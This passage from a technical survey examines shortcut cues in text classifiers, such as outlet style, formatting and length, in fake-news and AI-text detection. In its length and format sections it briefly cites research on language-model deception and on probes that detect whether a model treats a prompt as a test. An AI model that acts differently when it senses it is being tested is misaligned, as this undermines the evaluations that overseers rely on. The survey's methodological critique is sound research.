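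Some of that gap comes from the test's mix of sections rather than from the outlets. The unseen-outlet test has 300 articles from each section, whereas the corpus has far more on society than on science. Weighting the results by the corpus's mix raises the unseen-outlet accuracy to about 81%. The economy section was by far the hardest, with only 52% of its articles classified correctly. But a person who labelled 40 of these articles without knowing the outlet agreed with the publisher on just 55%. Outlets seem to define that section differently, and a classifier can't tell from an article's content how an unfamiliar outlet defines it.

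*Le Monde* supplied 38% of the corpus, so the model might have learned one newspaper's house style. Sobhy cut *Le Monde*'s share of the training data to match the next-largest outlet's and retrained the model. The F1 score on the unseen outlets, averaged over the seven sections, rose from 0.799 to 0.802, which is well within the margin of error. This is good evidence that *Le Monde*'s dominance did little harm, though the model could still have learned cues from all 13 outlets. Masking bylines, section headers and web addresses also changed nothing, but this check is almost uninformative because only four tokens in 199 articles matched.

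The source cue was also much weaker than in Stöckl's satire data, where the publisher completely determined the label. Here, nearly every outlet publishes in nearly every section, so knowing the outlet reveals little about the label.

### Where held-out tests mislead

A classifier may score lower on new sources simply because they cover harder subjects. In Zhou and colleagues' source-disjoint tests, the words most typical of correctly classified headlines often concerned sport, while errors were concentrated in political news. A classifier would therefore score lower on a test set with many political sites even if it made no difference that the sources were new.

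A model can also do better on unseen sources than on the ones it was trained on. Sobhy's model found 83% of the science articles from unseen outlets, but only 60% in a later sample from its training outlets. Sobhy attributes this to the unseen-outlet test drawing on publishers whose web addresses clearly identify science articles. Reporting results for each class and topic, on samples with the same mix, avoids some of these problems.

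A new source may also resemble an old one. Across Zhou and colleagues' five splits, RoBERTa's accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%. The sites it classified best were much closer to training sites with the same label in the model's representation. A classifier that relies on house style can therefore pass a source-disjoint test if the held-out outlets write like familiar ones. Zhou and colleagues expect newly created unreliable sites to differ from old ones, which would put performance in practice near the bottom of that range. Holding out whole groups of similar outlets would give a more realistic estimate.

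Different outlets sometimes print the same text. McRae's corpus has about 9.6 million agency articles but only 1.8 million distinct dispatches, so each appears about five times on average. Splitting that corpus by newspaper would put copies of the same dispatch in both the training and test sets. Sobhy checked for such overlap and found 16 near-duplicates among the 2,100 test articles, too few to affect the result.

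The developer has to decide what counts as a source. For news articles, it may be the news agency or the owner rather than the newspaper. For safety filters, it is often the dataset. The developer can then run a leave-one-dataset-out test, which means training on all the datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset.

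## Removing outlet names and rewriting style

When a test shows that a text's source predicts its label, a developer can delete whatever identifies the source. Deletion works for names and datelines but much less well for an outlet's writing style, which the developer would have to remove by rewriting the text.

### Stripping source marks

Verma cleaned the ISOT corpus before testing detectors on it, and similar steps suit most news collections:

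1. Drop the metadata. In ISOT, the field that gives every label away is the subject: the real articles have only "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and the fake ones have six others. Dates give some labels away too, because 2,926 fake articles fall outside the period that the real ones cover.
2. Delete datelines and agency names. "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Verma deleted the agency's name throughout each article, because it also occurs after the dateline.
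3. Delete bylines, links, email addresses, image credits and standard headers and footers. In a collection of Arabic news and satire, *Fake or Real?* (2020) found "Give your opinion" repeated in BBC articles and "Special for The Limits" in articles from a satirical site of that name.
4. Remove duplicates after cleaning but before splitting the data. Two copies of an article may become identical only once their datelines are gone. Without this step, 19.4% of the ISOT test articles also appeared word for word in the training set, so a classifier could label them from memory.

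Even a few leftover marks may affect a classifier. In the film reviews that Eshuijs and colleagues altered, names that appeared in just 0.1% of the training texts had a significant effect. The effect remained significant when the names occasionally appeared with the opposite label.

### Cleaning one class creates a new cue

Each cleaning rule has to apply to every class. *M4GT-Bench* (2024), a collection for detecting AI-written text, lists cleaning rules for its human-written texts, such as deleting line breaks left over from PDF conversion. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) reports that, in two related collections, all the human-written abstracts contained line breaks, as did 53% and 66% of the machine-written ones. If a developer deleted line breaks from the human abstracts only, every abstract that still had one would be machine-written.

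Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the formatting of both classes instead. This raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.65 for detectors trained on collections with a formatting cue and tested on collections without one.

The Kaggle version of ISOT has a one-sided cue of this kind. In *Detecting Fake News Using Machine Learning*, a high-school research paper, Norman (2023) noticed that the fake articles lacked quotation marks, apostrophes and dashes. Removing these characters from both classes lowered a classifier's accuracy from 99.97% to 97.89%, which means about 70 times as many errors.

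The same cleaning has to run when the classifier is in use. Kirichenko describes a machine-written Russian text from which the cleaning software removed emphasis markers. The wording stayed the same, but the software then counted some headings as prose. All six detectors tested on the text switched from "machine" to "human", with the probability of machine authorship falling from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23. Kirichenko recommends publishing the cleaning software and fixing its version, as developers do with a model's weights.

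### What cleaning did to the ISOT scores

Verma measured the effect of each step with logistic regression, a simple word-weighting classifier. Its inputs were TF-IDF scores for words and word pairs. A term's score is high when the term is frequent in an article but rare in the corpus.

| What the classifier received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.000 |
| Title and body, uncleaned | 0.9935 |
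| Title and body, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Title and body, datelines and agency name removed | 0.9886 |
| Title and body, both steps | 0.9814 |

With shuffled labels, the AUC was 0.497, so the procedure itself was not leaking the answers.

Earlier researchers had expected more from cleaning. *FakeSwarm* (2023) removed the source information from ISOT's articles and judged the cleaned data to be as unbiased as possible. It even described the subject field as uninformative.

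Verma then ranked single words by their weight in the classifier and deleted the strongest ones, along with any word pairs that contained them.

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 500 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

The strongest signs of a real article included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of newswire reports, while the strongest signs of a fake one included "video", "watch" and "featured image". A stricter cleaning rule would have removed the image credits, but it could hardly have removed every ordinary word that is more common in newswire reports than on websites.

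Other experiments suggest that the signal is easy to find and widely spread. Training on 543 articles, 2% of the training set, gave an F1 of 0.933, and titles alone gave 0.927. A vocabulary of 5,000 terms worked slightly better than one of 175,000.

Verma concludes that the classifier had learned a style of writing. Style is probably a large part of what it learned, but the strongest words also included "obama", "hillary" and "republican", which reflect topic. The deletion test shows that the signal is spread over many words, but it doesn't measure how much of that signal is style.

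### Why deleting words achieves so little

Many weak cues can add up to a strong one. Suppose that *n* words each carry a little independent evidence about the source, and that a word's average score differs between two equally common classes by *d* standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best possible accuracy is

accuracy = Φ(*d*√*n* / 2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With *d* = 0.04, a single word gives an accuracy of 50.8%, barely better than guessing, but 10,000 such words together give 97.7%. Deleting 1,000 of them lowers this only to 97.1%. To bring it down to 75%, the developer would have to delete nearly 8,900 words, and with them most of the text.

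Real words carry overlapping information, and some are more predictive than others, so the numbers in this example are only illustrative. Verma deleted the most predictive words first, which is one reason F1 fell faster than it does here.

Removal works better when the cue consists of a small set of marks. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a classifier on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the rate of line breaks. In three collections with a strong formatting cue, standardising the format reduced the classifier's F1 from 0.95–1.00 to about 0.75 or slightly less. Standardising made almost no difference in three other collections, where the main cue was average word length, because formatting rules can't change word length.

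### Tests on new topics and later dates

Verma next tested whether the cleaned classifiers still worked when the articles' topics or dates changed. In the topic-disjoint split, the real articles covered American politics in training and world news in testing. The fake articles' subject categories also differed between training and testing. In another split, Verma trained the classifiers on older articles and tested them on newer ones.

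The table compares Verma's best linear classifier with DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model with about 66 million parameters. Both used the same articles and splits. For the balanced F1, Verma repeatedly discarded real test articles at random until the share of fakes matched the share in the random split.

| | Random split | Split by date | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake share of test articles | 46.1% | 11.3% | 11.9% |
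| Linear: F1 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.807 |
| Linear: balanced F1 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.943 |
| Linear: average precision | 0.9995 | 0.996 | 0.948 |
| DistilBERT: F1 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.259 |
| DistilBERT: balanced F1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.689 |
| DistilBERT: average precision | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.871 |

On new topics, the linear classifier's F1 fell by 18 points, but restoring the original class balance recovered most of the loss. Verma therefore attributes most of the drop to the change in class balance and a poorly chosen threshold, and treats the 5.2-point fall in average precision as the actual loss in the classifier's ability to tell the classes apart.

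This probably blames the class balance too much. Fakes were just as rare in the split by date, where F1 was still 0.977, so their scarcity does little harm when the classifier is good. The main difference on new topics was that the classifier wrongly flagged about 5.5% of real articles, up from about 0.6%, judging by the published figures. Because real articles outnumbered fakes by more than seven to one, even this error rate meant that 30% of all flags were wrong.

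Average precision also depends on the class balance, so a fall in it is a less clear sign of lost discrimination than Verma suggests. But it was 0.996 in the split by date, which had almost the same share of fakes, so most of the fall to 0.948 seems to be lost discrimination.

The split by date did not reveal the problem because it changed the events in the news but not the publishers. Reuters still supplied all the real articles, its house style hardly changed over the period, and the same kinds of site supplied the fakes. A cue that predicted the label in the older articles therefore also predicted it in the newer ones.

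### DistilBERT's larger drop

DistilBERT did better than the linear classifier on the random split but much worse on new topics, where it flagged about 77% of the real articles as fake. This problem did not show up in validation, where its F1 was 0.9995 on articles from the training topics. A better threshold could have raised its test F1 to 0.80, but choosing one would have required labelled articles on the new topics.

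DistilBERT scored below the linear classifier on new topics in all five runs with different random seeds. Its average precision was 0.861 on average and 0.923 in the best run, compared with 0.948 for the linear classifier. DistilBERT processed only the first 256 tokens of each article, but doubling this limit barely changed its score on the random split.

Verma attributes the result to a more powerful model learning the source shortcut more thoroughly. However, the real articles came from Reuters in both training and testing, so a model that had only learned to recognise Reuters should have passed. DistilBERT probably also relied on features of Reuters' political coverage that are missing from its world news. The result therefore suggests that a larger model can rely more on shortcuts in general, but it is weaker evidence that a larger model relies more on the publisher.

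The comparison was also not perfectly even, because DistilBERT received punctuation and digits, which Verma had mostly removed for the linear classifiers. The missing quotation marks that Norman found may partly explain DistilBERT's near-perfect score on the random split.

### Tests on other collections

Verma's detectors did hardly better than chance on political claims from LIAR, a collection with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Even after training on all 38,826 cleaned articles, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.54, the best linear classifier 0.56 and DistilBERT 0.57. None was as accurate as always answering "real", which would have been right 56% of the time. But the statements averaged 18 tokens and the articles 415, so the test changed the type of text as well as the source.

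Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, avoided this problem by testing on other collections of full articles. BERT trained on ISOT had an F1, averaged over the two classes, of 0.999 on ISOT, 0.354 on a different Kaggle collection and 0.224 on FakeNewsNet. A program that gave every article the same label would get the same score on the Kaggle collection, and one that always answered "fake" would get a similar score on FakeNewsNet.

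The model seems to have labelled almost everything that did not resemble Reuters as fake. However, Kishi and colleagues describe removing line breaks and stray symbols but not agency names, so the model may just have relied on the Reuters tag. Their experiment confirms that ISOT is a poor training set, but provides less evidence about what remains after cleaning.

When Kishi and colleagues added about 408,000 articles from a larger collection with more sources, each with its publisher's reliability label, the scores rose considerably, to 0.704 on the Kaggle collection and 0.589 on FakeNewsNet. The score on ISOT fell by less than a point. This is some evidence that outlet labels can be useful in training despite their errors, at least when the original data have so few sources.

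### Rewriting the text

If the cue is spread throughout the writing, a developer can have a language model rewrite the training texts so that the classes look more alike. In *RAZOR*, Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024) describe a way to do this without knowing the cues in advance. They tested it on short claims and sentence pairs, not news articles. A related method keeps the original texts and adds paraphrases or summaries of them.

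One of their datasets, FEVER, pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and the classifier has to decide whether the evidence supports or refutes each claim. People wrote many of the false claims by negating true ones, so the word "not" predicts "refutes". RAZOR leaves the evidence alone and rewrites claims in the training set:

1. Turn each claim into a list of numbers, *g*, based on the TF-IDF score and position of each word.
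2. Score how much each claim differs from the claims with the other label.
3. Ask GPT-3.5 Turbo for several new versions of the highest-scoring claims that keep the same label.
4. Ask the model in a separate session whether the evidence still supports or refutes each new version as before, and discard those that fail.
5. Replace the original with the lowest-scoring version that remains, then repeat until the two classes are as similar as possible on these measures.

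The score in the second step is

γ(*d*) = 1 − average of cos(*g*(*d*), *g*(*d′*))

where the average covers every claim *d′* with the other label. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions and lower when they differ. A high score therefore means that the claim's surface pattern is unusual for the other class.

The list *g* records where the distinctive words appear in a claim, but not which words they are. Balancing *g* does not directly balance vocabulary, which provides much of the signal in ISOT, so it might help less with news articles than with FEVER, where a single word in a short claim can change the whole pattern.

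### What rewriting gained

Yang and colleagues found that rewriting a sample of claims reduced occurrences of "no" and "not" by 36%. On a version of the FEVER test designed to exclude such shortcuts, BERT's F1 rose from 69.8% to 73.8% and RoBERTa's from 73.1% to 76.1%. In the natural language inference tests, the largest gain was from 62.8% to 67.9%, when BERT was trained on one dataset and tested on another. RoBERTa gained 1.5 points or less in each of those inference tests.

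These improvements are modest, and many of the smaller ones are within the reported variation. They also depended on which model did the rewriting. With Llama instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, BERT's F1 on the shortcut-free FEVER test was 69.6%, no better than without rewriting.

### What a rewriter can erase or add

A rewriter may change the content as well as the style. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the rewrite changed the claim that *Man of Steel* "is not a 2013 superhero film" to the claim that it is a 2013 romantic comedy. The label is still correct because the evidence refutes both claims, even though their meanings differ.

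News articles usually come without evidence that a second model could check. If the rewriter changed a figure or left out a qualification, an accurate article could become false and still carry the label "real". Rewriting could also remove useful evidence along with the style. For example, the word "said" is common in newswire writing, but it often shows that a reporter has attributed a statement to someone, which is a legitimate reason to trust an article more.

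Rewriting may also fail to hide the source. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five language models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another model had rephrased or translated the texts. News outlets may differ from one another in different ways than language models do, but these results are a reason not to assume that paraphrasing removes an outlet's style.

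The rewriter has a recognisable style of its own. RAZOR rewrites only the highest-scoring texts, and if most of these had the same label, the rewriter's style would become a new cue for that label. Rewriting both classes equally would avoid this, but the rewritten texts would still not be neutral. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that after language models rewrote people's texts, classifiers more often judged the writers to be older and to have stronger moral concerns.

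Before training the final classifier, a developer can look for these problems by repeating the source-naming test on the rewritten texts and comparing the share of rewritten texts in each label. People should also check a sample of the rewrites against the originals, because neither test would detect a changed fact.

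## Controlling length by truncation and matching

Rewriting can make two classes similar in style but still leave one three times as long as the other. Length is harder to remove than a dateline because it affects nearly everything a model computes from a text, but it is easy to measure, so a developer can check whether a control has worked.

### How a model senses length

A classifier doesn't need a word count as an input, because ordinary language models pick up length in several ways:

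- Token positions: the model marks each token with its position, and only a long text has a 300th token.
- Padding: software processes texts in batches and fills up the shorter ones with blank tokens. The model should ignore these, but if the software averages over them by mistake, the amount of padding reveals the length.
- Word counts: unscaled counts add up to the length of the text.
- Pooled activations: many classifiers average the activations over all tokens, and this average changes with the number of tokens.

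The average of a sentence's word vectors retains some information about the sentence's length, which surprised the researchers who found it. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) averaged the word vectors of each sentence and trained a classifier to predict from the average which of eight length ranges the sentence fell into. The classifier was right 45% to 65% of the time, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common range. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so the classifier was not relying mainly on particular words.

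The explanation is statistical. Suppose that word vectors scatter around a mean *μ* with total variance *σ*², and treat the words as independent. The average of *n* word vectors then has an expected squared size of

|*μ*|² + *σ*²/*n*

The scatter cancels out as *n* grows, so longer texts have smaller vectors. Scaling every vector to the same size removes this difference but not the cue, because the direction changes too. The cosine between a text's average and *μ* is roughly

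|*μ*| / √(|*μ*|² + *σ*²/*n*)

If *σ*² is 25 times |*μ*|², the cosine is about 0.53 for ten words and 0.89 for a hundred.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found the same pattern in real text, where words are not independent. They cut 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths, averaged the activations of DeBERTa (a pretrained language model) for each comment and scaled the resulting vectors to the same size. The average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. A second model was even more sensitive to length and a third was hardly affected, so developers have to check the effect of length on their own model.

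*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes this crowding mainly to changes of meaning within a text rather than to length itself. Both may contribute, and longer texts usually cover more topics. Either way, a classifier can still infer length from the activations.

*How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that language models encode how much output they still have to write, so a probe applied to a model partway through its own response could pick up the response's eventual length.

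### An artificial length gap

Baillargeon and Lamontagne came across the problem in insurance, where files on very costly claims differ in length from files on ordinary ones. To study it in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks* (2023), they created a length gap in four public datasets, two of product and business reviews and two of sentence pairs. In the Yelp reviews, for example, they kept only negative reviews longer than 127 tokens and positive reviews shorter than 127 tokens for training. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa and tested it on texts with the same length pattern and on texts with the pattern reversed.

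On all four datasets, the model was 100% accurate when the test data had the same pattern as the training data. When the pattern was reversed, accuracy was 0% on three datasets and 13.3% on the fourth. Models trained on the original data scored almost the same on both tests.

In earlier tests by Warstadt and colleagues, sentence length and grammar predicted the labels equally well, and RoBERTa made little use of length. The result may differ here because length was the more reliable cue. It predicted every label in the altered training data, while even a good sentiment model mislabels a few reviews.

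Baillargeon and Lamontagne next let the two classes overlap in length and tried two remedies. The first was to drop every training text whose length fell outside the overlap. The second was to use RoBERTa's own word predictor to lengthen texts in the short class by inserting words, and to shorten texts in the long class by replacing pairs of words with single ones. The table gives their accuracy figures for Yelp.

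| Overlap in length | Same pattern | Reversed pattern | Full test | Full test, texts dropped | Full test, texts altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (original data) | 98% | 97% | 97.6% | – | – |
| 80% | 99% | 89% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 99% | 43% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 73.9% |
| 25% | 100% | 19% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 79.1% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 56.0% | impossible | 69.0% |

Dropping texts worked well. At 25% overlap, the remaining reviews all had between 100 and 150 tokens, yet a model trained on them was 97.5% accurate on reviews of all lengths. Altering the texts helped in six of the eight settings across Yelp and Amazon, but it never restored full accuracy and made one result much worse. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a percentage point mean little.

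This is probably close to the best case for dropping texts. Yelp has about 500,000 reviews, so even a narrow length band leaves plenty of examples. The length gap between the classes was also artificial, so the reviews in that band were otherwise ordinary. In a smaller corpus with a natural gap, the few long texts from the short class might be unusual in other ways.

The researchers also trained parts of RoBERTa separately. Training only the embedding layer, which holds the token positions, did not produce the shortcut, but training only the layers above it produced the full effect. Training only the final classification layer produced a partial effect, with 98% accuracy when the test data followed the training pattern and 51% when it reversed that pattern. The pretrained activations therefore carried some length information. A larger RoBERTa and two other models relied on length just as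 heavily.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne consider the problem rare in public datasets. But *UNMASK* found a length cue in MNLI, one of the four datasets they used, where the label is more often "neutral" when the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first.

### A natural gap in Urdu news

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, studied Ax-to-Grind, a collection of 10,083 Urdu news items in which the fake ones average 117 words and the real ones 35. Haroon attributes this gap to the sources, since genuine breaking news often arrives as short wire dispatches and misinformation sites publish longer pieces.

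XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, had an F1 of 0.929 on held-out items from this corpus. Haroon then tested it on Notri-Fact, another Urdu corpus, where both classes average 160 to 170 words. F1 fell to 0.005, and the model labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake. A model trained on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind had an F1 of 0.771.

The model's accuracy was 50.1%, about the same as guessing, but the reported F1 score of 0.005 makes it look worse. Haroon describes that score as an average over the two classes, but a model that calls nearly everything fake would have an average F1 of about 0.33 on balanced data. The published counts fit the F1 for the "real" class alone.

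Haroon's explanation is that the model had learned to call long articles fake, and every Notri-Fact article looked long. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears:

- The averages may exaggerate the cue. The median item in Ax-to-Grind has 39 tokens and the mean is 96, so a minority of very long items accounts for much of the gap. Haroon did not report a length-only baseline.
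- A similar collapse occurred without a clear length cue. A model trained on WELFake, an English collection, had an F1 of 0.006 on ISOT. WELFake's fakes are somewhat longer than its real articles, but Haroon cut all inputs at 256 tokens and the average WELFake article has 1,127, so most articles in both classes probably filled the window.
- The sarcasm experiments don't support the explanation either. Haroon reports that a model trained on tweets collapsed on longer forum posts, and blames length. But the ironic and sincere tweets had the same average length, so length could not have predicted the label in training. Haroon also gives two accounts of this experiment, one in which it collapsed repeatedly and one in which a technical error prevented it.

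A more direct test would have been to remove the length gap from Ax-to-Grind, retrain the model and try it on Notri-Fact again. Haroon trained a model on items cut to 50 words, but tested it only on Ax-to-Grind.

### What each control changes

| Control | What enters the classifier | What it loses | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting at a common maximum | The opening of each text | The ends of long texts | Any gap below the maximum; datelines and bylines |
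| Cutting to the shorter class | Openings of nearly equal length | Most of each long text | Whether the text ends naturally; datelines and bylines |
| Sampling windows | A passage from anywhere in the text | The surrounding context | Texts shorter than the window; house style |
| Matching length distributions | Whole texts, but fewer of them | Texts without a counterpart of similar length | Small gaps within each bin; vocabulary and format |
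| Comparing within length bands | Whole texts, since only the scoring changes | Precision, because each band has fewer texts | Length itself, which the classifier can still use |
| Normalising feature vectors | Rescaled features | The size of each vector | The direction of each vector |

### Truncation

Consider a real item of 35 words and a fake one of 117, the averages in Ax-to-Grind.

| Cut at | Real item | Fake item | Share of the fake item lost |
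|---|---|---|---|
| 128 words | 35 words | 117 words | 0% |
| 50 words | 35 words | 50 words | 57% |
| 35 words | 35 words | 35 words | 70% |

Truncating at 128 words shortens only the longest fakes in the corpus, so it leaves the length gap between a typical real item and a typical fake one intact. Truncating at 35 words closes most of the gap but removes 70% of a typical fake item. Some gap remains because many real items are shorter than the average real item.

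Haroon's 50-word cap lowered F1 by only 0.007, to 0.922. The first 50 words may contain enough content to classify the item, or the model may have used the remaining difference in length, since a typical fake item would still have 50 words after the cut and a typical real one 35.

Trimming texts in pairs gives exactly equal lengths. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) does this for AI-text detection, trimming each human text and its machine-written counterpart to the length of the shorter one. This can create a new cue, because the shorter text keeps its natural ending while the longer one stops abruptly. If one class is usually shorter, a classifier can identify it from the ending. For a detector of AI-written Kazakh, Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, cut every text in both classes after its last complete sentence, which removes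 the broken sentence but still leaves the conclusion missing.

Shorter inputs also contain less evidence. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text on the same texts cut to three lengths. Its AUC was 0.95 at 256 tokens, 0.90 at 128 and 0.81 at 64. At a 5% false positive rate, the share of AI-written texts it caught fell from 80% to 40%. Some loss of accuracy after truncation is therefore normal and doesn't show that the classifier relied on length.

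For news, the biggest drawback of truncation is that it normally keeps the opening, where datelines and bylines appear. Truncating to 35 words would leave "(Reuters)" in nearly every real ISOT article and remove most of the content a classifier might use instead. Source marks therefore have to be removed before truncation.

### Sampling windows

A developer can instead take a passage of fixed length from a random place in each text. Most passages taken from a long article will miss the dateline. Texts shorter than the fixed length still stand out, so the developer has to exclude them or choose a length that nearly all the texts reach.

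Taking one window per text is safer, because taking several from each long article would give long articles more weight in training. If a text does supply several windows, they all belong in the same set, either training or test.

The main weakness of using windows is that each one is given the label of the whole article. If an article is fake because of one invented quotation, most of its windows contain nothing false, and the classifier can learn to call them fake only from their style or topic. Windows therefore suit labels that hold throughout a text, such as whether a machine wrote it, better than labels that depend on a single claim.

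### Matching lengths

Matching keeps texts whole and selects them so that the classes have similar lengths. Closer matching leaves fewer texts. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared prompts that require reasoning with factual questions and found that length alone separated them with an AUC of 0.994. Pairing prompts of nearly identical length left only 20 examples. Nabi then drew on more datasets and matched the classes in bins of ten tokens, which gave 400 examples.

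After this looser matching, length alone still gave an AUC of 0.66, and a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.99. Nabi's probes scored 1.00, but they could have relied on the same differences in vocabulary, so the score is weak evidence that they had detected reasoning.

Matching lengths within a tolerance can also leave a systematic difference in length. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) matches each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. If the machine answers tended to fall in the upper part of that range, they would still be longer on average. A length-only baseline on the matched data would detect this.

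Padding the shorter texts avoids discarding data. *Rift* (2026), a study of deception in language models, added repeated "Note:" tokens to its honest prompts because the prompts that asked for lies were longer. The difference it measured in the model's activations remained after padding. This check compared a single measurement across 20 facts. Padding would be riskier with a trained classifier, because filler that appears in only one class identifies that class perfectly.

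Even a small difference in median length between human and machine texts can matter. In Ozaman's Kazakh data, the median was 175 words for human texts and 153 for machine texts, but 18.5% of the machine texts were under 120 words, compared with only 0.5% of the human texts. A fine-tuned detector wrongly flagged 7.6% of human passages as machine-written at full length and 24.4% when Ozaman cut them to 50 words.

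Ozaman then trained a version of the detector on human passages cut to typical machine lengths, along with short excerpts from both classes. This lowered the false positive rate on 50-word passages from 26.9% to 13.2%, but writers of short passages were still falsely flagged far more often than writers of long ones.

### Comparing texts of similar length

Testing within length bands shows whether a classifier can do anything besides measure length. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, applied this test to predicting how many separate statements a sentence contains. Token count had a rank correlation of 0.749 with the human counts, better than any other predictor they tested. Token count can't rank two sentences with the same number of tokens, but a probe on the sentence's activations ordered such pairs correctly 67% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing,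 so it must have picked up something besides length.

Narrow bands control length better but contain fewer texts. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares AI-written and human reviews within a single band of 261 to 672 words. That is better than no control, but the band is wide enough that the AI-written reviews could still be much longer on average.

Controlling for length can change a study's conclusion, as Liu and Shu show. An earlier study by Liu had found that comments by conservative Reddit users, unlike those by liberals, became more alike after ChatGPT appeared. The conservatives' comments had also been getting shorter until 2022, when their length levelled off. Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of similar length, and the replacements reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. When they sorted comments into five length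 bands and compared them only within each band, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Normalising the features

Even a simple word counter can still use a text's length after its vector is rescaled. Suppose a text has *n* different words with equal weight, and the developer scales its vector to size 1. Each word then has a value of 1/√*n*. A linear classifier that adds up these values gets √*n*, which is 5.9 for a text of 35 different words and 10.8 for one of 117.

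Subtracting the average vector is another common correction. In Liu and Shu's experiment, it turned the steady rise in similarity into a U-shape, so very short and very long comments both stood out. It can also distort real differences. In data from an experiment on story writing, subtracting the average and rescaling made stories written with AI help look more varied than the others, though they were more alike.

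### Equal lengths, different formats

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that a classifier can score almost perfectly by using a shortcut, even after careful length matching. The study examined probes meant to detect whether a language model represents a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and real user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose.

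The median length was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the user requests. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of user requests for each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. A probe trained on these prompts separated the two kinds almost perfectly.

Devbunova then had another language model rewrite user requests as benchmark-style questions, for instance with four answer options. The rewrites were meant to keep the purpose of the original requests, but the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

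The remedy, which Devbunova calls paired training, was to train on all four combinations of purpose and format. The conversational test items were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing dialogue reasoning.

| Prompts | Classified as tests, standard training | Classified as tests, paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
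| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Paired training clearly stopped the probe from relying on format alone. It is less clear that the probe learned to recognise tests. All the conversational test items came from one dataset, and one model rewrote all the user requests, so the probe could have learned to recognise the four sources. Devbunova also did not match the lengths of the two added groups, and the conversational items were shorter. A leave-one-dataset-out test would help settle the question.

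### When length is real evidence

Length sometimes belongs in the decision. The simplest case is certainty, since a longer text gives a classifier more to go on. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, analyse detectors of AI-written text that average a score over all tokens. These averages vary more in short texts, so more human texts cross the threshold by chance. If a developer sets the threshold on texts of *n*₀ tokens, the false positive rate at *n* tokens is

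1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n*/*n*₀))

where *z* is 2.33 for a rate of 1% at *n*₀. The rate rises to 5.0% for texts half as long and 12.2% for texts a quarter as long.

The formula assumes that the average score of human texts does not change with length. This held for one detector, Binoculars, for which a threshold meant to give 5% false positives on 200-token texts gave 29.4% on 10-token texts. For a detector based on how predictable each word is, the average did change, and the false positive rate fell to 1.0%.

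Setting a separate threshold for each length kept the average rate at 5% throughout. Ozaman found that such thresholds accounted for most of the drop in false positives in the Kazakh detector too. They lowered the false positive rate on 50-word passages to 1.5% without length-matched training and to 1.3% with it.

Using a separate threshold for each length doesn't make up for the lack of evidence in short texts, though. Binoculars detected 59% of machine-generated texts at 200 tokens but only 10.5% at 10 tokens. Janga and Zhan therefore recommend giving no verdict at lengths where a detector catches too few machine-generated texts.

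Length can also be a legitimate part of the signal. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) keeps a score that grows with the length of an answer, arguing that the method is not told in advance which model writes longer answers. Removing the effect of length changed the AUC for single answers by at most 0.01 in all but one comparison, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.81. Reporting the AUC with and without the effect of length, as this paper does, lets readers judge how much length contributes.

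In practice, a length difference is worth keeping only if it will predict the label in the same way where the classifier is used. The gap in Ax-to-Grind fails this test, because a genuine report doesn't become less true when a newspaper prints a longer version. Baillargeon and Lamontagne's insurance files are a harder case, because a costly claim may really produce more paperwork. But the researchers wanted early warnings, and if the paperwork accumulates over time, a file may still be short when a warning would be most useful.

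## Testing with edited and adversarial examples

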